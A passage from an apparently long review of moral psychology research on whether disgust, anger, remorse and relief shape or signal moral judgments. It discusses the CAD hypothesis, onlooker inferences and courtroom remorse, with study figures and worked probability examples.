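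The findings on telling emotions apart and on guessing the hypothesis are the most relevant of these to affect-as-information, because they concern whether people know where a feeling came from. The ginger and propranolol experiments show only whether weakening a bodily reaction changes a judgment. None of these experiments gave randomly chosen participants another explanation for their disgust, as Schwarz and Clore did with the strange room. A researcher could do this by exposing everyone to a faint bad smell and telling a randomly chosen half that the ventilation makes people queasy.

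### People who are easily disgusted

Disgust as a personality trait is much more reliably related to moral judgment than induced disgust is. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23 between how easily disgusted people are and how harshly they judge wrongs. This converts to a d of about 0.47, which is more than four times Landy and Goodwin's figure for induced disgust, but the two figures measure different things.

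The influence could run the other way. Landy and Goodwin suggest that people with strict standards may pay more attention to body odor or dog mess that someone failed to clean up, and so feel disgusted more often. Political views could also affect both traits, since conservatives tend to be more easily disgusted and, in some circumstances, more punitive. More correlational studies of this kind, however large, won't settle which explanation is right.

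The relationship also appears with other emotions and with acts that aren't moral wrongs. Landy and Piazza (2019), in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, asked 202 people how strongly they would feel various emotions in response to things like moldy leftovers. People who expected to feel more disgusted judged moral wrongs more harshly, with a correlation of 0.30. They also judged imprudent acts, such as eating junk food, more harshly, with a correlation of 0.31. For the imprudent acts, anger was a better predictor than disgust. In another study, with 251 people, sensitivity to sadness predicted condemnation of wrongs at least as well as sensitivity to disgust did.

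Landy and Piazza also had 300 people rate pictures. The more easily disgusted people found unattractive faces less attractive, but if anything they liked landscape paintings more. Disgust sensitivity seems to go with stronger opinions in general, including favorable ones. Landy and Piazza argue that affect-as-information theory predicts this pattern, because people with stronger feelings would have stronger evidence for whatever they are judging. A tendency to choose higher numbers on questionnaires could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it, because people who gave higher ratings for feeling calm did not judge wrongs more harshly.

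Landy and Piazza acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause and effect. The same limitation applies to Salvo and colleagues' comparison of trait disgust (0.54) with induced disgust (0.30). They describe trait disgust as having the stronger effect on morality, but their figures show only that being easily disgusted and being morally strict often go together, not that becoming less easily disgusted would make a strict person more lenient.

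## Whether anger and disgust mark different kinds of wrong

Even if disgust does little to make people judge more harshly, it could reveal what kind of wrong they have in mind. Suppose a woman at the next table overhears the man's story about his foster parents and wrinkles her nose. If disgust mainly accompanies purity violations, the friend can infer that she finds something in the story degrading or unnatural. A scowl would instead suggest that she thinks someone was hurt or treated unfairly. This works only if onlookers react to different wrongs with different emotions and the friend can tell those emotions apart.

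### The CAD hypothesis

Rozin and colleagues' CAD triad hypothesis pairs contempt with community, anger with autonomy and disgust with divinity (or purity). The name comes from the initials that the three emotions and Shweder's three ethics happen to share. They expected plenty of exceptions and claimed only that the pattern would be substantial when averaged over many violations.

The hypothesis applies to people who witness or hear about another person's wrong. It doesn't cover the man's own remorse or the friend's queasiness, which came from the restaurant's bins.

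To test it, the team gave students in Philadelphia and Hiroshima a list of short situations, each involving "a PERSON". This person might be hearing about a man who comes home drunk and beats his wife (autonomy), watching a teenager start dinner before everyone else at the table has food (community), or hearing about a 70-year-old man who has sex with a 17-year-old (divinity). Some students looked at six photographs of faces, two for each emotion, and picked the one the person would most likely make. Others chose between the words "contempt", "anger" and "disgust", or their Japanese equivalents. Both groups could also answer that nothing fit. Allowing for those answers, random choices would have matched the hypothesis about 29% of the time. The actual matches were:

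| Violation and predicted emotion | US, faces | US, words | Japan, faces | Japan, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community, contempt | 66% | 28% | 53% | 26% |
| Autonomy, anger | 57% | 58% | 53% | 46% |
| Divinity, disgust | 71% | 79% | 53% | 46% |

In every case the students chose the predicted emotion more often than either of the others. They made that choice an average of 60% of the time in the United States and 46% in Japan. "Contempt" matched its predicted violation least often because nearly half of the answers about community violations were that none of the three words fit.

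Rozin's team considered whether contempt might just be a reaction to milder wrongs, because students thought the community violations were less serious than the autonomy violations. To check, they compared four of the worst community violations with four mild autonomy violations. American students still chose contemptuous faces more often than angry ones for the community violations (56% to 34%) and angry faces more often for the autonomy violations (53% to 39%). In another study, 20 American students made the faces themselves. The team had linked 14 facial movements to particular emotions in advance, and 13 of them were most strongly associated with the predicted kind of violation.

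The link between disgust and divinity is weaker than the table suggests. It rests on only five situations, and three of them are eating rotten meat, touching a corpse and biting into an apple with a worm in it. American students chose a disgusted face for these three about 85% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the other two, incest and the 70-year-old man. When a separate group of American students classified the situations, only 11% considered eating rotten meat a violation of divinity. Someone eating rotten meat would look disgusted for reasons that have nothing to do with morality, and that person isn't an onlooker to a wrong.

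The students often disagreed with the researchers, and with each other, about what kind of wrong a situation involved. On average, only 43% of the American students and 40% of the Japanese students chose the most popular classification for a situation. Rozin's team had counted pushing into a line as an autonomy violation, for example, but both groups more often called it a violation of community. The results still supported the hypothesis fairly well when the team used the students' classifications instead of its own. All 24 correlations between a kind of violation and its predicted emotion were positive, with an average of 0.49.

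The experiments also measured what students thought an onlooker would feel, rather than what onlookers feel. Much of the research on appraisals has the same limitation.

### Evidence for separate links

If disgust is specifically about impurity, disgusted people should judge purity violations more harshly, but not other wrongs. Horberg, Oveis, Keltner and Cohen reported this pattern in 2009. In one of their studies, people who felt disgusted condemned purity violations more than people who felt sad did, but the two groups judged injustice alike. The valence version of the theory cannot explain this difference, because both emotions are unpleasant. Disgust involves more arousal than sadness, which might make any judgment more extreme, but then the disgusted group should have judged injustice more harshly too.

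Seidel and Prinz (2013) compared disgust with anger by playing people unpleasant sounds. Irritating noise made them harsher about crimes against other people, and the sound of vomiting made them harsher about "unnatural" acts. The appraisal version predicts this pattern for a judge's own emotions. However, given how the experiments on tastes and hand-washing fared in larger samples, these results need repeating on the same scale before they can count as strong evidence.

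Anger and disgust at the act itself also differ. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla (2007) varied whether an act broke a taboo about the body. Once they controlled for anger, only the bodily taboo predicted disgust. Anger was associated with harm, including harm that participants presumed even though the story described the act as harmless. An onlooker who is angry about a purity violation may therefore believe that it is also an autonomy violation.

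Russell and Giner-Sorolla (2011) found that asking people to think of circumstances that might change their opinion of a wrongdoer reduced their anger but left their disgust largely intact. If the woman at the next table is angry with the man, she may calm down on learning that his foster parents had also threatened his wife, but if she is disgusted, she will probably stay disgusted. Her disgust is then a poor guide to whether he had an excuse, since she would feel it either way.

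### Sacrilege without germs

Many supposed purity violations involve blood, sex, corpses or excrement, all of which can spread disease. People may be disgusted by the risk of infection and object to the act for some other reason. In *CAD or MAD?*, Royzman, Atanasov and colleagues (2014) tried to separate the two reactions by describing divinity violations that posed no such risk. People who imagined witnessing them expected little nausea, gagging, loss of appetite or desire to move away, but many expected to want to retaliate, which is typical of anger. The result was similar when people chose between facial expressions instead of describing their reactions.

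Royzman's team also examined reactions after American military personnel burned copies of the Koran, and again found mainly anger. That case alone is limited evidence, because people may resent an insult from a foreign army whatever they think about purity. The team therefore wrote new stories in which an irreverent member of the participant's own group committed the sacrilege. Anger still predominated, even when people imagined committing the act themselves. The team concluded that anger is the main response to moral wrongs of every kind.

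Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015), in *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, reached a similar conclusion by including disgusting acts that were morally good, such as a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets. They had 90 students read 22 stories, choose the one word that best described their reaction to each, and rate its intensity. Stories with possible sources of infection averaged 1.9 for disgust on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 0.2 for stories without any. Across the stories, disgust was almost unrelated to immorality, with a correlation of 0.08.

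Allowing only one word per story probably exaggerates this result, since a student who was both angry and disgusted had to leave one out. In the team's other study, 400 people could report as many emotions as they liked. The more immoral the act, the more anger (a correlation of 0.53) and disgust (0.46) they reported. When the researchers controlled for the other emotion, the correlation fell to 0.36 for anger and 0.22 for disgust.

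Kayyal and colleagues interpret signs of infection very broadly. In an earlier experiment, people who had been told that cloned meat was free of disease still reported disgust at someone who knowingly ate it. Kayyal's team replies that any unfamiliar food may set off an evolved fear of infection, whatever people are told about it. They also count violence as a sign of infection because it can involve blood. This may be right, but if unfamiliar meat and a beating both count, it is hard to think of a purity violation that wouldn't.

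### "Disgusting" and "gross"

English speakers call many things disgusting that don't turn their stomachs, such as tax evasion by a billionaire, so it is hard to know what people mean when they tell a researcher that a wrong disgusts them. In one well-known set of results, people reported more "moral disgust" than anger, contempt or sadness in response to many kinds of wrong, but the researchers had put "moral" only in front of "disgust". Kayyal and colleagues point out that when others corrected this, people reported more anger than disgust.

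Kollareth, Brownell and colleagues (2022), in *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?*, dealt with the problem by asking people how "grossed-out" they felt as well as how disgusted. They ran four studies with 80, 96, 1,312 and 376 Americans, using stories based on other researchers' work. They also separated purity violations that threatened the wrongdoer's own health, such as eating a chocolate bar out of a trash can, from those that did not, such as selling one's soul on a dare or writing "666" in a Bible.

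The threats to health made people feel grossed out and disgusted, but hardly angry. The other purity violations produced less emotion overall, and people more often felt disgusted by them than grossed out. Three of the studies also included autonomy violations. These made people angry, as the CAD hypothesis predicts, but also about equally disgusted. People reported more disgust at autonomy violations than at purity violations. Conservatives and liberals showed much the same pattern, so the results don't simply reflect a shortage of people who care about purity.

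A purity violation is also supposed to taint the soul. In the largest study, people rated each act's effect on the soul from 1 (extremely beneficial) to 7 (extremely tainting), with 4 as neutral. Autonomy violations averaged 6.21, purity violations unrelated to health averaged 5.33, and threats to health averaged 4.44. Ratings of immorality followed the same order, at 6.43, 5.38 and 4.50. Most earlier studies had asked only how immoral an act was, without letting people call it neutral or good, which can make harmless acts look like minor wrongs. When people in the first study had those options, they rated nine of 13 supposed purity violations, including wearing clothes that didn't match, as less than "barely immoral".

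This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use disgust as a sign of a special kind of wrong, though some of the problem comes from the choice of stories. The autonomy violations were much worse than the purity violations, and worse acts tend to produce more of every unpleasant emotion. The researchers chose milder autonomy violations for their last study, but people still thought those were worse than the purity violations. The first study also left out stories that mixed health with religion or were highly unusual, such as thinking of scripture while defecating. Defenders of the purity domain might say those are the clearest examples of purity violations.

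Their data also give some support for a specific link between disgust and purity violations. In all three studies that included autonomy violations, disgust ratings followed immorality ratings more closely for purity violations than for autonomy violations. But feeling grossed out did not predict how immoral people found an act in any of the four studies. So when people called a purity violation disgusting, they seem to have been expressing disapproval more than nausea.

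Kollareth and colleagues suspect that wrongs differ by degree, and that anger rises with severity whatever the kind of wrong. Some psychologists go further and argue that the mind has no special mechanisms for anger, disgust, harm or purity. On this "constructionist" view, the mind builds emotions and moral judgments from the same general ingredients, including how bad and how aroused a person feels and the concepts the person has learned. Harm and anger would then go together because they share ingredients, and the link between them need not be exclusive.

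### Reading an onlooker's anger or disgust

People might believe that onlookers' emotions follow the CAD pattern even if they don't. The friend could then confidently draw the wrong conclusion from the woman's disgust. Heerdink and colleagues tested what people conclude from an onlooker's emotion. They changed only the emotion and asked what was wrong with the behavior. They chose ambiguous behavior because people should rely more on someone else's reaction when they can't tell for themselves.

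In the first study, 174 Dutch participants read about a group of friends who receive a free platter of fried snacks at a restaurant. Elsa starts eating greedily, and Hanna watches her with either anger or disgust. In some versions Hanna also exclaims "You cannot do this!" or "I think you cannot do this!" Participants then rated how much the group would see the behavior as an autonomy violation (unfair or harmful to others) and as a purity violation (distasteful or contaminating).

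The second study used video, partly because the word "disgusted" might simply have reminded people of words like "distasteful". The 154 participants watched a student pour liquor into her cola outside a classroom while another woman, either a teacher or a fellow student, looked on with a neutral, angry or disgusted expression. In the third study, 399 people from several countries imagined walking past two employees, Ben and Tom, who were discussing something Ben had done that morning. Participants weren't told what Ben had done. Some read that Tom expressed strong anger about it, some that he expressed strong disgust, and some read nothing about his feelings.

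The table shows average ratings, on scales of 1 to 7 in the first two studies and 1 to 5 in the third. The snack figures come from the version in which Hanna says nothing.

| | Anger: autonomy | Anger: purity | Disgust: autonomy | Disgust: purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy eating | 5.42 | 3.15 | 5.18 | 4.28 |
| Drinking, fellow student watching | 4.01 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 4.37 |
| Drinking, teacher watching | 4.20 | 3.26 | 3.90 | 4.07 |
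| Ben's unknown act | 3.15 | 3.07 | 3.20 | 3.39 |

In each study, as Heerdink's team predicted, autonomy ratings were higher relative to purity ratings after anger than after disgust. Nearly all of this difference arose because disgust raised the purity ratings. Autonomy ratings were barely higher after anger than after disgust, and for Ben's unknown act they were no higher. People apparently treat disgust as a weak clue to impurity, and anger as a sign that something is wrong, without much indication of what.

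In the first study, the act mattered far more than the onlooker's emotion. Participants thought that taking all the snacks was mainly selfish, even when Hanna was disgusted. The difference between the autonomy and purity ratings explained 35% of the variation in people's answers, while the effect of Hanna's emotion on that difference explained 2.7%. Her emotion made hardly any difference to the purity ratings when she said "I think you cannot do this!", so a few words of explanation may be enough to replace what an expression conveys.

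Ben's case is the purest test, because participants could judge him only from Tom's emotion. When Tom showed no emotion, the autonomy and purity ratings were 2.13 and 2.10. Both rose by about a point when he was angry or disgusted. The overall effect of Tom's emotion explained 27% of the variation in the ratings, while its effect on the difference between the two ratings explained only 0.4%. Anger and disgust were about equally effective at suggesting that Ben had done something inappropriate, so almost all of the 27% comes from whether Tom showed a hostile emotion at all.

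Heerdink and colleagues combined these three studies with three others and estimated the difference between the effects of anger and disgust at d = 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.64). By that estimate, about 62% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw anger would lean further toward judging the behavior an autonomy violation than a randomly chosen person who saw disgust. This is compatible with the 0.4% figure. People who thought Ben had behaved badly tended to give high ratings for both kinds of wrong (the correlation was 0.87), so even a fairly consistent difference between the two ratings accounts for little of the total variation. The three other studies used more familiar situations and had less clear results.

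The studies also may not have separated the emotions cleanly. When the fellow student in the video looked angry, viewers rated her as more disgusted (6.13) than angry (5.57), although the actor had practiced from pictures of typical expressions. The team also collected the video data in two batches, eight months apart. One batch compared anger with disgust and the other compared disgust with a neutral face, so no participants were randomly assigned between anger and neutrality. This is less of a problem for the comparison between anger and disgust, because the same batch included both.

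Heerdink and colleagues argue that the constructionist view can't readily explain their results. One person felt the emotion and another made the inference, so the link can't come from a bad feeling that the emotion and the judgment have in common. The researchers also think the inference is unlikely to come from associations between concepts, because silent video worked about as well as words. This second argument is less convincing, because a viewer who recognizes an expression as disgust has already applied the concept and could then think of contamination, just as a reader would. The purity questions were only about the body, so the studies can't show whether disgust makes people suspect a spiritual violation.

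### What people mean by showing disgust

An onlooker's expression is partly a message, and she may choose it for what it will convey about her. Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla (2017) found that laypeople tended to interpret disgust as a sign that someone was condemning a wrong on moral grounds, and anger as a sign that the person's own interests were at stake. Participants also said they would express disgust to show that their objection was moral. If the friend shares these assumptions, he or she may take the woman's disgust at the man more seriously than her anger, because disgust would make her seem to have no stake in the matter.

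These findings concern what people mean by a word or a facial expression, not whether they feel sick. A person can wrinkle her nose at a fraud to show that she considers the fraudster beneath her, without feeling any nausea. That would explain why Royzman's team found so little sign of bodily disgust at sacrilege, while other researchers keep finding that people describe many kinds of wrongs as disgusting.

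The choice between anger and disgust may also depend on who the victim is. Molho and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to choose a disgusted face over an angry one when a wrong targeted someone else than when it targeted them. They also linked anger to direct aggression, such as confronting or hitting the offender, and disgust to indirect aggression, such as gossip and exclusion. This resembles the pattern in the 56-society study of sanctions.

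Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Disgust, Anger, and Aggression*, add that people respond differently to the same wrong, even one that involves no sex or source of infection and angers most people. If so, a disgusted onlooker may differ from an angry one in temperament, or in what she wants to do about the offender, while agreeing completely about what he did wrong.

Disgust may also be a response to the offender's character. *Beyond Purity* reports that people feel disgust at apparent bad character as well as at impurity. Someone's desire to cause harm was more closely tied to disgust, and the resulting harm to anger. On this account, the woman could be disgusted because the man sounded pleased to have hurt the people who raised him. Her disgust would bear on his character, and she could feel it about a plain autonomy violation.

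### How much each emotion reveals

The CAD match rates show how often people expect a particular emotion after a particular kind of wrong, such as disgust after a purity violation. The friend instead needs to know how often there has been a purity violation when someone shows disgust. That also depends on how common each kind of wrong is.

The American results for faces give a rough idea. Students chose a disgusted face for 71% of divinity violations, 15% of autonomy violations and 8% of community violations. If the three kinds of wrong were equally common, the chance that a disgusted face was about a divinity violation would be

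71 / (71 + 15 + 8) = 76%.

The corresponding figure for an angry face and an autonomy violation is

57 / (57 + 27 + 10) = 61%.

The friend would have put each at 33% before seeing any face, so both emotions would be useful clues, with disgust the more useful of the two.

But the kinds of wrong are unlikely to be equally common. Suppose that people at dinner complain about harm and unfairness ten times as often as they complain about impurity, and leave community violations aside. The chance that a disgusted face is about impurity is then

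(1 × 71) / (1 × 71 + 10 × 15) = 32%.

The chance of a purity violation falls to 25% if we use the 50% match for the two sexual situations instead of the figure that includes rotten meat. The face still raises that chance from 9%, but an autonomy violation remains much more likely. And if disgust is at least as common a response to autonomy violations as to purity violations, as Kollareth's results suggest, the woman's disgust gives the friend no reason to suspect a purity violation.

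Disgust is a stronger marker when other evidence suggests it is the bodily kind. In Kollareth's studies, feeling grossed out distinguished threats to health from other purity violations much better than disgust did. So if the woman says "gross" and pushes her plate away, something in the story probably struck her as physically revolting, but that wouldn't indicate that she thinks it immoral. If she says "that's disgusting" about a man who cut off his foster parents, she most likely just disapproves. The friend would learn almost as little about the kind of wrong from anger, since people expect and report it in response to cruelty, cheating and sacrilege alike.

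## What remorse and relief tell a judge

An onlooker's anger or disgust counts against the man who disowned his foster parents, but his own remorse counts both for and against him. If he tells his friend that he feels sick about what he did, he is admitting a wrong, yet most people who heard him would judge him less harshly. On the valence version of affect-as-information theory, his unpleasant feeling should instead make the whole episode look worse.

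### The same grimace after harm and after help

In *I'll Know What You're Like When I See How You Feel*, Ames and Johar (2009) showed 91 people short scenes in words and photographs. In one harmful scene, a manager named Tina tips over her assistant's coffee, which runs across the desk and onto the assistant's pants. In one helpful scene, Brian agrees to help a colleague with a big project on a busy Friday afternoon. Depending on the version, Tina and Brian grimaced and looked down, smiled and nodded, or showed no particular emotion. Participants then rated what each person felt, what they intended and what they were like.

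People who had done harm made a better impression if they grimaced than if they looked neutral (d = 0.60). With a difference that size, a randomly chosen participant who saw the grimace would think better of the harm-doer than one who saw the neutral face about 66% of the time. But people who had helped made a worse impression if they grimaced than if they smiled (d = 0.89). Since the grimace improved one impression and damaged the other, its valence alone cannot explain the effect. A more complicated rule could, such as "feeling bad about harm is good, and feeling bad about helping is bad". But an observer has to know what the feeling is about to apply that rule, which makes it close to the appraisal version.

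Ames and Johar think that people use the display to work out what someone intended. Participants rated the intentions of grimacing helpers and grimacing harm-doers about equally (4.34 and 4.09 out of 7). The better harm-doers seemed to feel, the worse the impression they made, but this relationship shrank from −0.39 to −0.13 once the researchers controlled for inferred intentions. This fits their explanation, but participants supplied all the ratings, as in Hareli and Hess's job-interview study, so their impressions of the harm-doers may have shaped the intentions they inferred.

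The grimace wasn't clearly a sign of remorse, either. Ames and Johar combined sadness, embarrassment, guilt and anger into one measure of negative feeling, and Tina might only have been annoyed about the coffee.

### What follows from remorse, and what doesn't

*Judging Remorse* (Zhong, 2015) summarizes a definition of remorse by the psychologist Michael Proeve and the legal scholar Steven Tudor as a distressing emotion that comes from accepting personal responsibility for doing harm. From the man's remorse, the friend can conclude that the man accepts the norm he broke, that he didn't intend the harm or doesn't endorse it now, and that he won't do it again. The table shows how each conclusion should affect judgments of wrongness, blame, punishment and character.

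| What the friend infers | Wrongness | Blame | Punishment | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He accepts that he broke a norm | Confirmed | Higher if his responsibility was in doubt | No direct change | Better |
| He did not intend the harm | Possibly lower | Lower | Lower | Better |
| He no longer endorses what he did | No change | No change | Lower | Better |
| He will not do it again | No change | No change | Lower | Better |

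Remorse is weakest as evidence of intention. A man can plan something for months, do it and regret it bitterly a year later. His remorse is evidence of what he thinks now. An immediate reaction, like Tina's grimace as the coffee spills, is better evidence of what someone meant to do.

Without that inference, remorse shouldn't make the act seem any less wrong. The experiments suggest that people are less careful than this.

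### From remorse to a lighter penalty

Darby and Schlenker (1989), in *Children's reactions to transgressions*, had second and fifth graders judge a child who had damaged another child's property. The child had a good or a bad reputation, apologized or didn't, and later sounded remorseful or happy when talking about the incident. The judges found the remorseful child more likable and less blameworthy, and thought the child had better motives. They also thought the damage was more likely to have been an accident, so the child's feelings afterward affected what they believed about the child's intent at the time.

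When a child with a bad reputation showed remorse, the judges thought the child was more worried about being punished. This resembles discounting, since fear of punishment is another explanation for looking sorry. The judges gave the least punishment to remorseful children with good reputations, which Darby and Schlenker interpret as a sign that the judges wanted punishment to reform the offender.

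An apology, by contrast, reduced punishment whatever the child's reputation, even if the child was cheerful about the damage later. If judges valued an apology only as evidence of remorse, it should have lost its effect once the child seemed happy. Darby and Schlenker suggest that apologizing and forgiving may be such an ingrained routine that an apology helps automatically. In their earlier study, *Children's reactions to apologies* (1982), more elaborate apologies led to less blame and punishment. Seventh graders responded to them more than younger children did, presumably because they understood the convention better.

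Adults seem to reason from remorse to character. In *Heinous crime or unfortunate accident?* (Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Tsoudis, 1994), students read confessions by drivers who had killed someone with a car. Some drivers appeared remorseful and others did not. Remorse changed what kind of person students took the driver to be, which in turn affected the sentences they recommended. Robinson's team had predicted this from affect control theory, a sociological theory in which emotions show whether an act fits the identity of the person who did it. A decent person who has killed someone should be distraught, so if a driver is calm, the death may seem less out of character.

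Gold and Weiner (2000), in *Remorse, confession, group identity, and expectancies about repeating a transgression*, asked why confessing often improves what others think of a person, even though accepting responsibility ought to increase blame. In three studies that examined remorse, the amount of harm, its personal relevance and the wrongdoer's group, remorse had the largest overall effect on measures of forgiveness. It mostly changed whether participants thought the cause of the behavior was stable, meaning that it would still be there next time, and this affected whether they expected the person to do it again. Gold and Weiner conclude that a confession probably has to include remorse to improve those expectations.

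Robinson's team and Gold and Weiner each looked for the route their own theory proposed, so their results don't show which route matters more. The two routes also overlap, because a driver's character affects how likely another crash is.

If showing remorse helps wrongdoers because it leads people to expect better behavior, it should stop helping when the behavior doesn't improve. Ames and Johar tested this with 145 people, some of whom read about a colleague, Janet, who let them down at five meetings in a row, for example by arriving late and unprepared. After the first meeting, participants had a better impression of Janet if she looked distressed than if she looked neutral (3.62 against 3.24 out of 7). By the fifth, this benefit had apparently disappeared (2.08 against 2.05), although the change was not quite statistically significant. So if the man had also disowned a brother and two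 friends, and been sorry every time, his friend should give him little credit for being sorry now.

The valence version could still be right in one way, if the man's remorse makes the friend feel warmly toward him and the friend then uses that warm feeling as evidence. The valence that matters would then be that of the friend's feeling, not the man's. Ames and Johar allow for something like this when they suggest that observers may need to feel a harm-doer's remorse in some form before it can soften their judgment. Researchers could test the idea as they would for a mood, by giving some participants another explanation for their sympathy, such as sentimental music in the room.

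### Juries, judges and probation officers

Courts officially take remorse into account. Fountain notes in *Silence and Remorselessness* that the US federal sentencing guidelines allow a lighter sentence for "acceptance of responsibility", and that many state courts treat remorse as a factor in punishment.

The best-known field evidence comes from jurors in death penalty cases in South Carolina. Eisenberg, Garvey and Wells (1998, cited in Fountain) found that jurors who thought the defendant was sorry were more likely to favor life imprisonment over death.

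The jurors had given long interviews to the Capital Jury Project, a national research effort. *The Emotional Economy of Capital Sentencing* (Garvey, 2000) describes the South Carolina data, which by then covered 187 jurors from 53 trials, 28 ending in a death sentence and 25 in life imprisonment. Because these jurors had decided real cases, their answers have an advantage over those of students reading about imaginary drivers. But the interviews took place between about three months and seven years after the trial, and jurors who had voted for death had a motive to remember the defendant as remorseless. Nobody independently assessed how remorseful the defendants had seemed.

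Garvey found a case in which a feeling probably did follow the vote. Sympathy led some jurors to vote for life, but many who voted for death also said they felt sympathy or pity for the defendant. Garvey suggests that some of them felt sorry for him because they had condemned him. Jurors' votes could influence their beliefs about remorse in the same way, which would make the correlation a poor measure of how much remorse changes sentences.

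*The Double-Edged Sword of Remorse and Emotions* (Greberman and Berryessa, 2025) reports interviews with 151 probation officers and 61 state judges in the United States. The probation officers, who recommend sentences, took remorse as a sign that a defendant might be less responsible and have had less criminal intent. They also thought a remorseful defendant was more likely to reform and less dangerous to the community. Like the schoolchildren, the officers inferred intention from an emotion that came after the crime.

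The judges were more cautious. Many suspected that defendants were faking remorse, and most seemed to think that remorse rarely reduces a sentence drastically. They still found it useful. One explained that if defendants have already started thinking about what they did, the courts "perhaps do not need to intervene as strongly". This is a reason for a lighter punishment, and the judge could accept it without thinking the crime was any less wrong.

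It is harder to say how much remorse helps a defendant in controlled experiments. *The 'emotional defendant effect'* (van Doorn and Kunst, 2025) reviews 32 experiments on whether a defendant's emotions affect verdicts or sentences. It found that showing some emotions may help a defendant more than showing none. The effect appeared almost only in studies of students. Students were the participants in 23 of the experiments, and only two experiments tested legal or other professionals.

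Many experiments compare a remorseful defendant with one who shows no emotion, so part of what looks like a benefit of remorse may be a penalty for seeming calm. People expect someone who has done serious harm to be upset, and van Doorn and Kunst discuss research suggesting that a flat manner makes defendants seem dishonest.

### When remorse doesn't help

Van Doorn and Kunst cite evidence that jurors may be more likely to convict a defendant who expresses remorse, because remorse implies responsibility. Greberman and Berryessa add that it can lose a convicted defendant an appeal. Yet remorse may count in a defendant's favor when a judge decides how long the prison sentence should be. The meaning of remorse thus depends on the question, as the meaning of a mood did in Leonard Martin's experiments.

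An innocent defendant may look callous because he has nothing to be remorseful for. A guilty defendant who stays silent on his lawyer's advice may look callous too. Fountain quotes the judge Richard Posner, who held that bragging about a murder or laughing while someone described it would show a lack of remorse, but silence would not. The man at dinner may be in a similar position. If he shows no remorse about his foster parents, he could be cold, or he could be right that he did nothing wrong.

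Judges may also suspect that someone is faking remorse. A defendant who cries before sentencing has an obvious reason to cry besides being sorry, so the theory predicts that judges will discount his tears. Augmentation should have the opposite effect, making remorse more convincing when showing it requires a sacrifice. Szanton (2025) cites several experiments in which people judged apologies more sincere if the person apologizing had to sacrifice something to make them. If the man drove all night to apologize to his foster parents, his friend would have more reason to believe him than if he sighed over dessert.

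It is unclear whether judges can tell real remorse from fake. The Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Susan A. Bandes* describes the legal scholar's argument that failing to show visible remorse in court is one of the strongest influences on sentencing, although there is no evidence that anyone can evaluate remorse reliably. According to the abstract in the American Judges Association's *Remorse & Judging* (2020), she also finds that judges rely on body language and unstated rules about what counts as remorse. Probation officers told Greberman and Berryessa that some female officers had trouble reading male defendants, some officers struggled with gang members, whose lives were very different from their own, and others were suspicious of remorse in people with psychiatric illnesses. Even a judge who gives remorse the right weight in sentencing could be unfair if they recognize it more easily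 in some people than in others.

*Defendant Remorse, Need for Affect, and Juror Sentencing Decisions* (2012) describes an experiment in which consistent remorse seems to have backfired. The researchers showed 184 students a video of a man convicted of killing a store attendant during a robbery. He gave either a remorseful apology for the death or a shallow one about his own family and missed opportunities. He also either cried and hung his head while the judge spoke, or looked bored and smiled. The students then chose between the death penalty and life in prison without parole.

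He seemed more remorseful when he cried, with an average rating of 4.00 out of 5, than when he didn't, with an average of 3.34. His words made no clear difference to those ratings, but 75% of the students who heard the remorseful apology chose life imprisonment, compared with 80% of those who heard the shallow one. The students were more lenient when his words and behavior didn't match than when both were remorseful or both were not.

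The researchers suggest that students suspected the fully remorseful defendant of acting. If so, the students should have rated him as less remorseful than his crying alone would predict, but the ratings show no reliable sign of that. Another suggestion is that the crime was too serious for remorse to help. This could explain why remorse had no benefit, but not why a defendant whose signals conflicted did better. The finding is odd enough that it should be replicated before anyone uses it to advise defendants.

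The idea that remorse stops helping an offender after an extreme crime is still plausible. In the table of inferences, remorse reduces punishment mostly by suggesting that the offender needs less correction. That matters little to a juror who wants a murderer to die for what he did rather than for what he might do next.

### Relief depends on what someone feared

Relief is a pleasant feeling about something bad that either did not happen or has stopped. Sweeny and Vohs (2012) call the first kind near-miss relief and the second task-completion relief. In their research, near-miss relief made people think more about how things could have been worse, and feel more isolated from others, than task-completion relief did.

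If the man had dreaded a terrible scene with his foster parents and they took the news quietly, he would feel near-miss relief. His friend could infer that he had expected them to be hurt or furious, and so knew he was doing something serious. If he is relieved that a miserable phone call is over, he feels task-completion relief. That suggests he did not enjoy making the call, which counts in favor of his character. Relief that years of nagging have ended would also be task-completion relief, but it would be evidence about why he cut them off.

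People seem able to take the first step in such inferences. *People Form and Use Inferences Based Purely on Others' Simple Affective Responses* (Dashti, Hare and Vollberg, 2026) reports four studies in which participants inferred how high someone's expectations had been just from that person's emotional reaction to an outcome. The inferences also affected participants' broader impressions of the person and participants' choices in resource-division games. An observer could infer from someone's relief that they had expected a worse outcome, but would still have to find out whom it would have been worse for.

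Suppose a driver glances at his phone, hits a cyclist on a dark road and doesn't stop. The next morning he reads that the police have no witnesses and that the cyclist will live. If he is relieved that nobody saw him, his relief counts against him. It shows he knew he had something to hide, which matters to blame if he later says he thought he had hit a pothole. It also suggests he was worrying about himself while the cyclist was in the hospital.

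If he is relieved that the cyclist lived, the same pleasant feeling counts in his favor. He evidently did not want the cyclist dead, so his character looks better, and there may be less need to teach him what he put at risk. But his relief doesn't make it any more acceptable to look at a phone while driving, or to leave an injured person in the road. It also falls short of remorse, because someone who only read about the crash could be just as relieved.

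Some invented numbers show that the two kinds of evidence may not be equally strong. Suppose the friend initially thinks it equally likely that the driver cares only about himself and that he also cares about the cyclist. Perhaps 90% of selfish drivers would be relieved to hear that there were no witnesses, compared with 30% of caring ones. The chance that a driver who feels this relief is selfish is then

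(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

Now suppose that 90% of caring drivers would be relieved that the cyclist lived. Many selfish drivers would be too, perhaps 60%, because killing someone brings a longer sentence. The chance that a driver who feels this relief is a caring one is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

The friend's opinion moves by 25 percentage points in the first case and only 10 in the second. Relief about the victim is weaker evidence because even a selfish driver has a reason to feel it.

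### Little evidence on relief, more on pleasure

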